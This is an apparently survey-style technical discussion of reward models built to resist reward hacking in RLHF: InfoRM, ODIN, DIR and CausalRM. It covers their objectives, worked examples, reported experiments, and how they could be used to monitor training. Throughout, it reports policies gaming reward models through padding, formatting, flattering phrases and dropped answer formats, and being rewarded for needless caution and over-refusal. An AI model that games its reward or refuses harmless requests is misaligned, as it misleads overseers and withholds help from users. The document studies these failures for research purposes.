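An ordinary reward model learns any features that help it predict the labels, so its latent space may hold a lot of information unrelated to preference. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added an information bottleneck to training, which penalizes the latent representation for carrying information about the input. They wanted a reward that relies less on artifacts and a compact latent space in which hacked responses stand out. Their detectors need such a space, because CSI (Cluster Separation Index) measures how far clusters of policy responses lie from SFT responses, and the later MOP counts outliers. Both aims depend on which information the bottleneck keeps.

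### The objective

Let X be the reward model's input (a prompt with two candidate responses), Y the label that records which response the annotator chose, and S the latent representation. InfoRM's stated goal is

max I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y).

The preference term, I(S;Y), measures how much the latent representation reveals about the label. The compression term, I(X;S|Y), measures how much it reveals about the input beyond what the label already does. The constant β weights the compression term.

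Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are about cooking and half are about law. Annotators always choose the more accurate answer, which comes first in half the pairs. A latent representation that records only which answer is more accurate has a preference term of 0.69 nats and a compression term of zero. If it also records the topic, the preference term stays the same and the compression term rises to 0.69 nats. With β = 0.1, recording the topic lowers the objective from 0.69 to 0.62, so training should drop the topic.

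### Replacing mutual information with bounds

This example has only four kinds of input. With real text, computing I(S;Y) requires the probability of each label given a latent vector, which is an average over every input that could have produced that vector. The compression term requires the distribution of latent vectors averaged over all inputs with a given label. No dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and neither average has a formula when the encoder is a neural network.

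In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alemi, Fischer and colleagues optimized a lower bound on the information bottleneck objective instead of the exact objective, which came from 1999 work by Naftali Tishby and others. They derived the bound by replacing the unknown distributions with simple ones in a way that never increases the objective. Raising the bound therefore raises the guaranteed minimum of the real objective.

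InfoRM's derivation first replaces I(X;S|Y) with I(X;S). The encoder computes S from X alone, so once X is fixed, the label says nothing more about S. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) identifies this as a standard assumption of the method. It implies that

I(X;S|Y) = I(X;S) − I(S;Y).

Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;S) is at least as large as I(X;S|Y), and subtracting it instead gives a lower bound.

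The preference term equals H(Y) − H(Y|S), the uncertainty about the label before seeing S minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A second network, the decoder, estimates the label probabilities as q(y|s). An imperfect estimate can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, so

I(S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|s)].

H(Y) depends only on the dataset, and *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) drops it because it doesn't change during optimization.

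Finally, I(X;S) is the average KL divergence from p(s|x), the encoder's distribution for one input, to p(s), its distribution over all inputs. Since p(s) is unknown, Alemi's method uses a chosen distribution r(s), called the prior, in its place. This overstates the information by exactly KL(p(s) ‖ r(s)), which is never negative. Together, the three steps give

objective ≥ E[log q(y|s)] − β E[KL(p(s|x) ‖ r(s))].

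The first replacement makes little difference to the mathematics. Substituting the identity for I(X;S|Y) turns the stated objective into (1 + β) I(S;Y) − β I(X;S), so the stated objective at β = 0.1 has the same optimum as I(S;Y) − β I(X;S) at β = 0.091.

The fixed prior matters more because it makes InfoRM's penalty also fall on the information that separates chosen responses from rejected ones. InfoRM states the conditional objective, which penalizes only I(X;S|Y), but trains with the same prior for every label. Fischer's later conditional entropy bottleneck penalizes I(X;S|Y) directly, and *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that it learns a separate reference distribution q(s|y) for each label. According to *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020), Fischer's results compared favourably with those of the 2016 method, possibly because of this extra flexibility.

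Before comparing values of β between papers, it is necessary to check which term β multiplies. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* multiplies the prediction term by β, so a larger value there means less compression.

### The trainable loss

InfoRM starts from the SFT model and replaces its output layer with a linear layer that produces two numbers per latent dimension, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The latent vector is a random draw from the Gaussian distribution that these numbers define:

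s = μ + σε,

where ε is standard normal noise. Writing the draw this way is called the reparameterization trick. All the randomness is in ε, so the training algorithm can still calculate how a change in μ or σ would affect the loss. A small network then turns s into the reward.

For one labelled pair, the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + β (KL_chosen + KL_rejected),

where σ(·) is again the logistic function. The first part is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Each KL term compares a response's Gaussian with a prior that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension:

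KL = ½ Σ_k (μ_k² + σ_k² − 1 − ln σ_k²).

The table works this out for a latent space with two dimensions.

| | Means | Standard deviations | KL, dimension 1 | KL, dimension 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 1.5, −0.2 | 0.5, 0.9 | 1.44 | 0.03 | 1.47 |
| Rejected response | −1.0, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

Suppose the reward is the first latent number, and its noise draws are 0.4 and −0.6. The rewards are then 1.7 and −1.3, and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.05. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, so the total loss is 0.28.

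About 96% of the penalty comes from dimension 1, which the reward depends on. Dimension 2 adds almost nothing to the penalty because its distribution is nearly the same for both responses and close to the prior, so a sample from it carries very little information about the response.

The loss also limits how much information about a response a well-trained model can store. A reward model that ignored its input would have a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69 and no penalty. If a model minimizes the total loss, its total can't be higher than that, so at β = 0.1 its average KL can't exceed 6.9 nats per pair, or about 3.5 nats per response. That averages 0.03 nats for each of the 128 dimensions, about as much as dimension 2 holds for the chosen response in the table, so most of the dimensions must be close to pure noise.

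Miao and colleagues tested β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and dimension counts of 32, 64 and 128. GPT-4 win rates on harmlessness prompts were highest with β = 0.1 and 128 dimensions, the largest values tested. In their 2025 extension, they again found β = 0.1 best. Judging by MOP, lower values allowed hacking late in training, and values of 0.1 and above prevented it. Miao and colleagues recommend 0.1 over higher values to avoid compressing away useful information.

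### What the penalty removes

The KL term in the loss limits all information about the input, whether that information concerns accuracy, length or topic. Only the preference term favours some features over others, and it depends entirely on the labels. The loss therefore doesn't fully support Miao and colleagues' claim that the bottleneck filters out information irrelevant to human preference.

In the cooking and law example, training drops the topic because it doesn't predict the label. But the bottleneck doesn't favor accuracy over length if the more accurate answer is also always the longer one, as in the earlier example. A latent representation that records only length then scores the same on both terms as one that records accuracy.

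An information bottleneck may remove a weak artifact. In the Skywork data described earlier, the 65.5% preference for lists provides about 0.05 nats of information about the label. Recording exactly which response has the list takes 0.69 nats, which adds a penalty of 0.069 at β = 0.1. If nothing else predicted the labels, this penalty would exceed the gain, and the list wouldn't be worth recording. If annotators chose lists 75% of the time, the gain would be 0.13 nats and the model would keep the artifact. For the same reason, training could also drop a real virtue, such as an honest admission of uncertainty, if annotators favoured it only 55% of the time.

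A reward model can add features together in one latent dimension instead of storing them separately. Suppose quality and length are independent, each follows a standard normal distribution across responses, and annotators' choices depend on 0.8 × quality + 0.3 × length. The encoder stores a × quality + b × length plus noise. For a given amount of noise, the average KL depends only on a² + b². For any fixed value of that sum, the latent value predicts the labels best when a and b are in the ratio 8 to 3, the same as in the annotators' choices. Raising β makes both weights smaller relative to the noise but leaves their ratio unchanged, so the bottleneck doesn't reduce length bias in this simple case.

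The penalty should be more useful against memorization. A large network can fit a training pair by memorizing a phrase that happened to appear in the chosen response. Storing thousands of such coincidences takes a lot of information and doesn't help with new pairs.

Miao and colleagues support better generalization with a theorem that bounds the gap between training loss and expected loss by a quantity that shrinks as I(X;S) falls. The theorem applies to new data from the training distribution, but reinforcement learning moves the policy's responses away from it. The published formula also contains the square root of log I(X;S), which isn't a real number when I(X;S) is below 1 nat.

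### Evidence from response length and refusals

Miao and colleagues cite response length as evidence that InfoRM filters out irrelevant information. In 2024, they plotted average response length during reinforcement learning on 12 datasets, and policies trained with InfoRM produced much shorter answers than policies trained with a standard reward model. They found the same with Llama2-7B in 2025. They accept that people may value detail, and they count only length itself as irrelevant.

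The shorter answers under InfoRM are useful evidence about the policies, but they have more than one possible explanation. The InfoRM reward may depend less on length, or the InfoRM policy may have changed less overall. In the second case, an earlier checkpoint of the standard run might have had equally short answers. Comparing the two policies at the same gold reward, or at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, would help distinguish these explanations.

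It would be more direct to test the reward model itself. One could lengthen a response without adding content, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for their rewritten pairs, and check how much the reward changes. One could also train a simple regression to predict response length from the latent vector. The regression would fail if the bottleneck had removed information about length.

There is less evidence on over-refusal. Miao and colleagues report that reward models trained on data with many harmful requests tend to produce policies that refuse harmless ones, and that the bottleneck greatly reduces this. The 2024 paper supports this with three example prompts, which don't show how common the effect is. In 2025, GPT-4 also labelled fewer responses as hacked when the policy had trained with InfoRM. GPT-4's instructions counted excessive caution, repetition and irrelevant content as hacking,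 so the lower total could come from a drop in any of the three.

### The 2024 experiments

The 2024 simulation followed the design of Gao and colleagues. The gold model was based on Vicuna-7B, a chatbot fine-tuned from Llama 2. The proxies were Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. These models are very small by current standards.

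All the training data came from AlpacaFarm, a collection for simulating RLHF. Miao and colleagues used 10,000 demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and 20,000 preference pairs to train the gold model. The fine-tuned model generated two new responses to each of those 20,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled them to train the proxies. They used another 20,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

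With the standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score fell late in training while the proxy score rose, and label noise made this considerably worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising with or without label noise. InfoRM's advantage was larger than the gain from using a bigger standard proxy, and it held when the reinforcement learning prompts came from Flan, a different dataset. Adding a KL penalty to the standard proxy helped up to a weight of 0.001. Stronger penalties reduced the final gold score, and no setting matched InfoRM.

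The gold score makes this better evidence of reduced hacking than a win rate judged by GPT-4. However, the version with noisy labels is weak evidence about artifacts. Miao and colleagues reversed labels to simulate disagreement, not to favour a particular feature, so a proxy can fit the reversed labels mainly by memorizing individual pairs, which a bottleneck should be good at preventing. The version with clean labels is more relevant, although it doesn't show which features the standard proxy had wrongly rewarded.

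They also trained on real preferences, using Vicuna-7B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tried several learning rates and KL weights for the standard reward model and compared InfoRM with the best combination. GPT-4 preferred InfoRM's responses on 49% of helpfulness prompts and the standard model's on 19.5%, and the rest were ties. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM won 44.3% and lost 11.4%. On the Reddit summarization task, it won 68.6% and lost 9.8%.

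InfoRM's lead was smaller over WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. On AlpacaFarm prompts, InfoRM won 30.3% of comparisons with WARM and lost 29.2%, but it requires training only one reward model instead of several. InfoRM also improved results when used in an ensemble. A policy trained with an ensemble of InfoRM models won 48.7% of helpfulness comparisons against one trained with an ordinary ensemble, and lost 15.6%.

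### Accuracy on four newer models

For the 2025 extension, Miao and colleagues trained a standard reward model and an InfoRM reward model from each of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, again on Anthropic's data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each reward model got right, with the standard model first and InfoRM second. The last two columns use held-out pairs from the training collection.

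| Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9 → 68.7 | 62.1 → 63.3 | 40.6 → 46.9 | 73.6 → 73.7 | 72.3 → 72.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9 → 71.2 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 73.4 → 73.6 | 70.3 → 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 → 72.1 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 73.7 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 66.2 | 53.9 → 54.5 | 74.7 → 74.4 | 73.6 → 73.2 |

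InfoRM improved accuracy on four outside benchmarks for every base model, with gains of 0.8 to 3.0 points on one of them, HelpSteer. On the held-out Anthropic pairs, it made little difference apart from a 2.4-point gain on harmlessness with Llama3-8B, and accuracy fell slightly with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that reduces overfitting to a particular dataset.

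The differences are modest, and the table has only one figure per reward model. Random seeds alone caused larger differences in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, so the slight losses may be chance. The RewardBench gains are more convincing because they appear for all four base models, but they shrink as the standard model improves, from 3.8 points for the weakest base model to 1.2 for the strongest. Four models are only weak evidence that stronger models benefit less.

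RM-Bench is the most relevant benchmark here because it was built to test reward models on subtle differences in content and on style. For every base model, InfoRM gained less on RM-Bench (0.4 to 1.2 points) than on RewardBench. A larger gain would be likely if the bottleneck removed stylistic artifacts as thoroughly as Miao and colleagues suggest.

### Training results and the decline on harmlessness prompts

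Miao and colleagues then trained policies against these reward models, using roughly equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The next table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost against policies trained with a standard reward model, as judged by GPT-4. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Policy | Helpfulness, opponent without KL penalty | Helpfulness, opponent with KL penalty | Harmlessness, opponent without KL penalty | Harmlessness, opponent with KL penalty |
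|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5 / 13.9 | 64.4 / 9.9 | 63.6 / 7.6 | 34.9 / 28.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5 / 20.1 | 63.1 / 12.1 | 69.2 / 6.5 | 25.1 / 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5 / 8.6 | 70.5 / 9.1 | 68.6 / 9.5 | 37.6 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 / 13.4 | 62.1 / 14.7 | 69.7 / 5.9 | 29.7 / 37.8 |

On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM clearly beat the standard reward model, both with and without a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, it easily beat the standard model without the penalty but had little or no advantage over the one with the penalty. With Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it lost to the latter more often than it won. The pattern was the same on PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate set of safety prompts.

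The win rates during training are consistent with this. InfoRM's win rate against the SFT model held up on helpfulness and AlpacaFarm prompts but declined late in training on harmlessness prompts. Miao and colleagues attribute the decline to residual hacking. To reduce it, they add a penalty during reinforcement learning, called IBL, which lowers a response's reward more the further it lies from the SFT responses in InfoRM's latent space.

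A likely reason is that caution predicts the labels in harmlessness data. If annotators often prefer the more cautious of two answers to a dangerous request, information about caution helps the reward model predict their choices, so the bottleneck won't remove it. The policy can then get a high reward by being cautious even when caution isn't needed. The published results fit this explanation but don't test it.

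The mix of training prompts also seems to matter. One comparison in the 2025 paper used two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. Its win rates are almost identical to those from 2024, which suggests that the earlier runs used the same mix. In that comparison, InfoRM beat the standard reward model with a KL penalty by 44.4% to 11.4% on harmlessness prompts. With Llama2-7B and equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, its lead was only 34.9% to 28.4%. The bottleneck appears to replace a KL penalty less well when training includes more harmlessness prompts, which tend to lead to hacking.

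The same six researchers wrote both papers, so the 2025 results extend their earlier work to more models but aren't an independent replication. Three of the Llama2-7B accuracy comparisons, on TruthfulQA and the two Anthropic sets, match the 2024 figures for Vicuna-7B exactly, so they add no new evidence. A later method, DIR, penalizes information about artifacts that the developer specifies, instead of all information about the input.

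## Separating quality from artifacts inside the reward model

Three other designs try to separate quality from artifacts inside the reward model instead of compressing everything, so that reinforcement learning can use the quality part and ignore the rest. ODIN separates out a single artifact, length. DIR works with any artifact that developers can label, and CausalRM tries to learn the separation from preference data without a list of artifacts. If the separation works, it could also help developers detect hacking, because they could check which part of the reward is rising.

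### ODIN: separate scores for quality and length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates quality from length because policies often exploit length by adding words without improving quality. Its reward model has two linear output layers, or heads, on the same latent vector, one for a quality score r_Q and one for a length score r_L, whereas an ordinary reward model has only one head.

Training combines three losses. One is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores:

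−log σ([r_Q + r_L](chosen) − [r_Q + r_L](rejected)).

Another pushes the length score towards correlating with length and the quality score away from it:

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where L is the number of tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The lowest possible value is −1. The last loss is |w_Q · w_L|, the absolute dot product of the two heads' weight vectors. It is zero when the vectors are perpendicular, so that the two scores depend on different directions in latent space. Chen and colleagues also normalize the weights, to stop the quality weights from shrinking to zero as a trivial way of lowering the last two losses.

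The two heads can disagree, as in this invented example:

| | Tokens | Quality score | Length score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, short and correct | 80 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Response B, padded and partly wrong | 300 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Suppose the annotator chose B. The sum of the quality and length scores gives that choice a probability of 0.65, for a loss of 0.44. The quality score alone would give it a probability of 0.31, for a loss of 1.17, and training would push the quality score towards B about twice as hard. Training with the length head therefore does less to raise the quality score of padded responses. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score, so the policy receives a reward of 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B.

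Chen and colleagues trained ODIN from Vicuna-7B on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. On test data, the Pearson correlation between its quality score and response length was −0.03. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings instead of values, was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on test pairs was slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

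The quality head still tended to favour longer responses when comparing two answers to the same prompt. It was right on 82.4% of pairs where annotators preferred the longer response, but on only 45.4% where they preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model scored 86.8% and 39.3%. Annotators chose the longer response in 66% of test pairs, so the quality head must have favoured it about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

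Both results are possible because the correlation covers responses to many prompts at once. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that score 0.5 and 1.5, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens that score 0 and 1. The correlation between score and length across the four answers is zero, but the longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts. Preference labels only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change how well the model fits them. Training can therefore lower the correlation by adjusting these constants while the preference for length remains, and a policy would still gain reward by writing more. Measuring the correlation between differences in score and differences in length within each prompt would prevent this, because the constants cancel.

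The trained policies provide better evidence for ODIN. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, and plotted GPT-4's ratings against average response length. At every average length of 210 tokens or more (the SFT model averaged 220), the best ODIN policies scored higher than the best policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary policies were tuned more, including with explicit length penalties. Eight college students also compared policies with similar average lengths and preferred ODIN's. Comparing policies at equal length rules out differences in length as the explanation for the results.

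ODIN requires developers to name the artifact in advance and measure it as a number. It also assumes that a linear correlation captures the artifact's relationship to reward. The rank correlations suggest that this assumption was adequate for OpenAssistant, but it can fail. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens are equally likely and score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation between length and score is zero even though length completely determines the score. Their mutual information is 0.64 nats.

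### DIR: mutual information with named artifacts

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore replace correlation with mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are statistically independent. The objective of their method, DIR, is

max I(P; x, y₁, y₂) − λ I(P; b),

where P is the reward model's prediction of which response people prefer, x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and b is a label for the artifact. For length, b records whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one.

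As with InfoRM, training replaces both terms with bounds, and minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss raises the bound on the first. For the second, Li and colleagues use the data processing inequality. Because the reward model computes P from its latent vectors H, P can't contain more information about the artifact than H does, so reducing that information in H is enough.

They estimate that information with CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound. A small classifier q tries to predict the artifact label from H, and the estimate is

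E[log q(b|H)] − E[log q(b′|H)],

where b′ is a label from a randomly chosen pair. The estimate is large when the classifier fits the true labels much better than shuffled ones. Suppose the chosen response is longer in half the pairs, and the classifier is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident. The two averages are −0.33 and −1.20, which gives an estimate of 0.88 nats. The true mutual information between the classifier's guess and the label is 0.37 nats, so the bound holds but is loose.

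Training alternates between two steps. The classifier first learns to predict the artifact from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' latent vectors. The reward model then updates to fit the preferences while making the classifier's task harder. (The printed loss has a minus sign that would increase the information if taken literally. The stated aim requires the opposite sign.)

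CLUB is a reliable upper bound only if the classifier is good. A classifier that always outputs 50% gives an estimate of zero, however much information the latent vectors contain. A low estimate could therefore mean that the artifact is gone or that the classifier fails to detect it. Training a new, larger classifier on the finished reward model would help distinguish the two.

To study length bias, Li and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct reward models on the Skywork preference data. The chosen responses in that dataset were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt), but a standard reward model still gave higher scores to longer responses on RM-Bench, with a correlation of 0.533. DIR is meant to eliminate bias, but it reduced the correlation only modestly, to 0.468, which was still the lowest of the methods they compared. This may be because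 b records which response is longer but not by how much, so the latent vectors can keep some information about length without penalty.

Training Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with DIR's reward model raised its average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.2%, the best result in the comparison. About three-quarters of that gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, and the average gain on the other eight was 0.9 points. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, DIR's policy averaged 679 tokens per response, against 754 for the starting model. A language-model judge also preferred the DIR policy's responses more often than those from policies trained with the other reward models.

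The formatting experiment is a cleaner test because Li and colleagues inserted the artifact themselves. They added a small number of false preferences to the training data, each ranking a bold or list version of a response above the same text without formatting. A standard reward model then scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50% when only the formatting differs.

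The sycophancy experiment added "Yes, you are right." to part of the HelpSteer3 preference data, more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. The reward models were then tested on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. In the most contaminated version, 80% of the data was affected and the phrase was in 70% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones. The standard model scored 79.7%, InfoRM 84.0% and DIR 86.2%. But with only 20% of the data affected and the same 70/30 split, InfoRM scored higher than DIR, 86.6% to 85.1%.

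DIR can target several artifacts at once, with one classifier for each, but the penalties may interfere. With 40% contamination, a model that targeted only sycophancy scored 88.6% on the adversarial pairs. Adding a length penalty reduced this to 84.4%, still above the standard model's 82.6%.

DIR drops ODIN's assumption of a linear link, but developers still have to name each artifact and label it in the training data. If the reward model overrates fabricated citations, a penalty on length and flattery won't stop the policy from learning to produce them.

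### CausalRM: learning the split from preferences

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model designed to separate quality from artifacts without naming the artifacts. It encodes the language model's final latent vector as two random vectors. The 128-dimensional z_c is meant to hold the causes of human preference, and the 512-dimensional z_nc everything else. The reward is a linear function of z_c alone. Each vector has a KL penalty like InfoRM's, and a decoder must reconstruct the original latent vector from both, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

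Nothing so far stops z_nc from containing information about quality. To remove this information, Yang and colleagues add an adversary, a linear head trained to predict the preferred response from z_nc. They connect it to the encoder through a gradient reversal layer (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2015). The layer passes z_nc to the adversary unchanged, but during backpropagation it flips the sign of the gradient before passing it to the encoder. The same training step therefore improves the adversary and makes z_nc less useful for predicting the preferred response.

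Suppose one entry of z_nc is 0.5 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, and the adversary multiplies this entry by 2. The adversary's score gap is then 1.0, which gives a loss of 0.31. The gradient of this loss with respect to the entry's difference is −0.54. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the loss weights, ordinary training would raise the difference to 0.55 and lower the adversary's loss. Reversing the gradient lowers the difference to 0.45 instead, which raises the adversary's loss to about 0.34 if its weight stays fixed. If reversal succeeds completely, the adversary does no better than chance, and its loss is 0.69.

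This adversary is poorly suited to isolating the artifacts that reward hacking exploits, because those artifacts predict the labels and the adversary pushes anything that predicts the labels out of z_nc. If annotators favour long responses, information about length helps the adversary, so gradient reversal removes it from z_nc. The reconstruction loss then encourages storing it in z_c, where it can affect the reward. No term in the loss distinguishes a cause of preference from a feature that merely correlates with it. Only the KL penalty on z_c discourages storing artifacts there, and it also penalizes information about quality.

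Yang and colleagues support the split with a theorem showing that the causal part is recoverable up to an invertible transformation. The theorem assumes that the data come from several environments, in which the artifacts vary while the causes of preference stay the same, and that the learned z_c has the same distribution in every environment. For example, if one group of annotators favours long answers and another doesn't, a method could in principle identify length as the unstable feature. But CausalRM's training loss has no term for environments, so the theorem doesn't show that training finds the right split. Chen and colleagues made a similar point earlier when designing ODIN, citing a general result that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions.

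The experimental results are better than this analysis suggests. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared in 30% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones. Compared with training and testing on clean data, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2% for a standard reward model, from 70.8% to 66.8% for InfoRM, and only from 72.3% to 70.6% for CausalRM. The phrase predicted the training labels very well, so relying on it would have helped CausalRM fit them. The paper doesn't explain what prevented this. One possibility is that the adversary's gradient also changes the underlying language model, which could suppress the phrase before the encoder splits the latent vector.

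They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems, where checking the final answer gives a reliable gold score. The table shows averages over two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH. GoalRM is an earlier method that uses a contrastive loss to learn to distinguish good responses.

| Reward model | Accuracy on preference pairs | Policy's accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
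| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

The InfoRM policy became much less accurate than the SFT model, which scored 66.9%, and its gold score fell sharply while its reward stayed high. Yang and colleagues found that the policy often left out the boxed final answer that the task requires. They used the KL weight of 0.1 that Miao and colleagues recommend, and a different value might have avoided the collapse. With CausalRM, reward and gold score moved together throughout training.

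Among responses chosen in the test data, CausalRM's average reward also varied much less with length. The standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.14 for a version without the split. Removing the adversary raised CausalRM's standard deviation to 0.13, so the adversary seems to matter. The comparison without the split is harder to interpret because all its accuracy figures match those of the InfoRM baseline exactly, which suggests that Yang and colleagues reused that model. If so, the two models differ in KL weight by a factor of a hundred as well as in the split.

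### Tracking which part of the reward rises

Developers could use any of these designs to monitor a run, but none of the three papers reports a test of this. ODIN provides the simplest signal. At each checkpoint, developers would use both heads to score the policy's and the SFT model's responses to the same prompts. Suppose the total score has risen by 1.3 in two runs. In one, the quality score accounts for 1.1 and the length score for 0.2, and in the other the figures are reversed. Developers could see this difference only by looking at the two scores separately.

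ODIN's separate quality and length scores are most useful for monitoring a policy that is trained against an ordinary reward model. If the policy trains against ODIN's quality score, the length score provides little more information than a word count and takes more compute. A rising quality score also doesn't prove that a run is free of reward hacking. If the policy learns to fabricate citations and the quality head overrates them, the monitor will attribute nearly all the gain to quality.

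DIR has no separate artifact score, and if the debiasing works, its classifier has little left to detect. An alternative is to score the same responses with both a standard reward model and a DIR model. If the policy has gained two standard deviations on the standard model but only 0.3 on the DIR model, the artifact DIR was trained to remove probably accounts for much of the gain. The standard deviation should be computed separately for each model, from its scores on SFT responses, because the two models use different scales. The gap could also come from ordinary disagreement between reward models, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be large even when only the random seed differed. Training several models of each kind would show how large a gap to expect by chance.

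In CausalRM, z_nc contributes nothing to the reward by design, but developers could still check how far it has moved from its usual values on SFT responses. A large shift would show that the policy has changed in ways that aren't supposed to affect the reward, which could be a harmless side effect. The adversary's scores might give a more specific warning. They should be unrelated to the reward, so a correlation between the two on new policy outputs would suggest that the split no longer works on those outputs.

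According to Yang and colleagues, RRM instead augments the preference data to remove artifacts that don't depend on the prompt. This can make a reward model more robust, but it doesn't produce a separate artifact score or latent vector to monitor.

### When length carries real detail

Length can also be a sign of quality. Suppose someone asks how to take a medicine, and the longer of two answers warns about a dangerous interaction. An ODIN monitor might attribute much of that answer's advantage to length and raise a false alarm. A policy trained on the quality score may get too little reward for adding the warning.

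Preference data alone can't show how much of annotators' preference for longer responses reflects quality. Suppose their choices depend on accuracy + 0.8 × length, where 0.5 of the 0.8 reflects useful detail that tends to come with length, and 0.3 is a bias towards long text. We can estimate only the total of 0.8 from the labels, however many we collect. A standard reward model treats all of it as quality, and ODIN is designed to treat all of it as an artifact.

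A score can be uncorrelated with length and still reward useful detail. Between two 300-token answers, the quality head can prefer one with a useful warning to one with padding. But it loses the average advantage of longer answers over shorter ones. ODIN was slightly less accurate overall than the ordinary reward model, a drop that Chen and colleagues consider insignificant given how much less its score correlates with length. Its accuracy fell by 4.4 points where annotators preferred the longer response and rose by 6.1 points where they preferred the shorter one. Some of the preferences it no longer predicted correctly may have been for real detail. The human study can't settle this, because it compared policies with similar average lengths and so didn't test whether ODIN's answers were too short.

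DIR's penalty is less strict in one respect, because it applies to the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. Longer responses can therefore win more often without being penalized. If the better response wins by one point whether it is longer or shorter, the reward difference contains no information about length. But if useful detail adds half a point, a longer winner might lead by 1.5 points and a shorter winner by only 0.5. The difference then contains information about which response is longer, so the penalty pushes the reward model to give less reward for the detail.

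Li and colleagues report how strengthening the length penalty affected results on RM-Bench. The benchmark's correct response is plainer than the wrong one in hard comparisons, the same in style in normal comparisons, and more elaborate in easy comparisons.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 73.6% | 88.9% | 69.4% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 71.3% | 74.9% | 70.2% |

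The stronger penalty raised accuracy by 16.5 points on hard comparisons and lowered it by 14 on easy ones. Much of the loss on easy comparisons may be harmless, since a reward model that judged only correctness would score about the same on easy, normal and hard comparisons. The 2.3-point drop on normal comparisons is more worrying. Style doesn't help there, so the drop suggests that the penalty removed some information about correctness. Accuracy on RewardBench also fell considerably at λ = 10. Li and colleagues respond that the weight is adjustable, and they use λ = 1 in their main experiments. Choosing the weight by benchmark accuracy is sensible, but the best value on a benchmark depends on how often length is useful there, which may differ from how often it is useful to the policy's users.

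The most direct way to separate detail from padding is to vary them independently. One could add a useful fact to one copy of an answer and equally long filler to another, then ask people to compare all three versions. In the example above, comparing the original with the filler copy would measure the 0.3, and comparing it with the useful-fact copy would measure the 0.5 and the 0.3 together.

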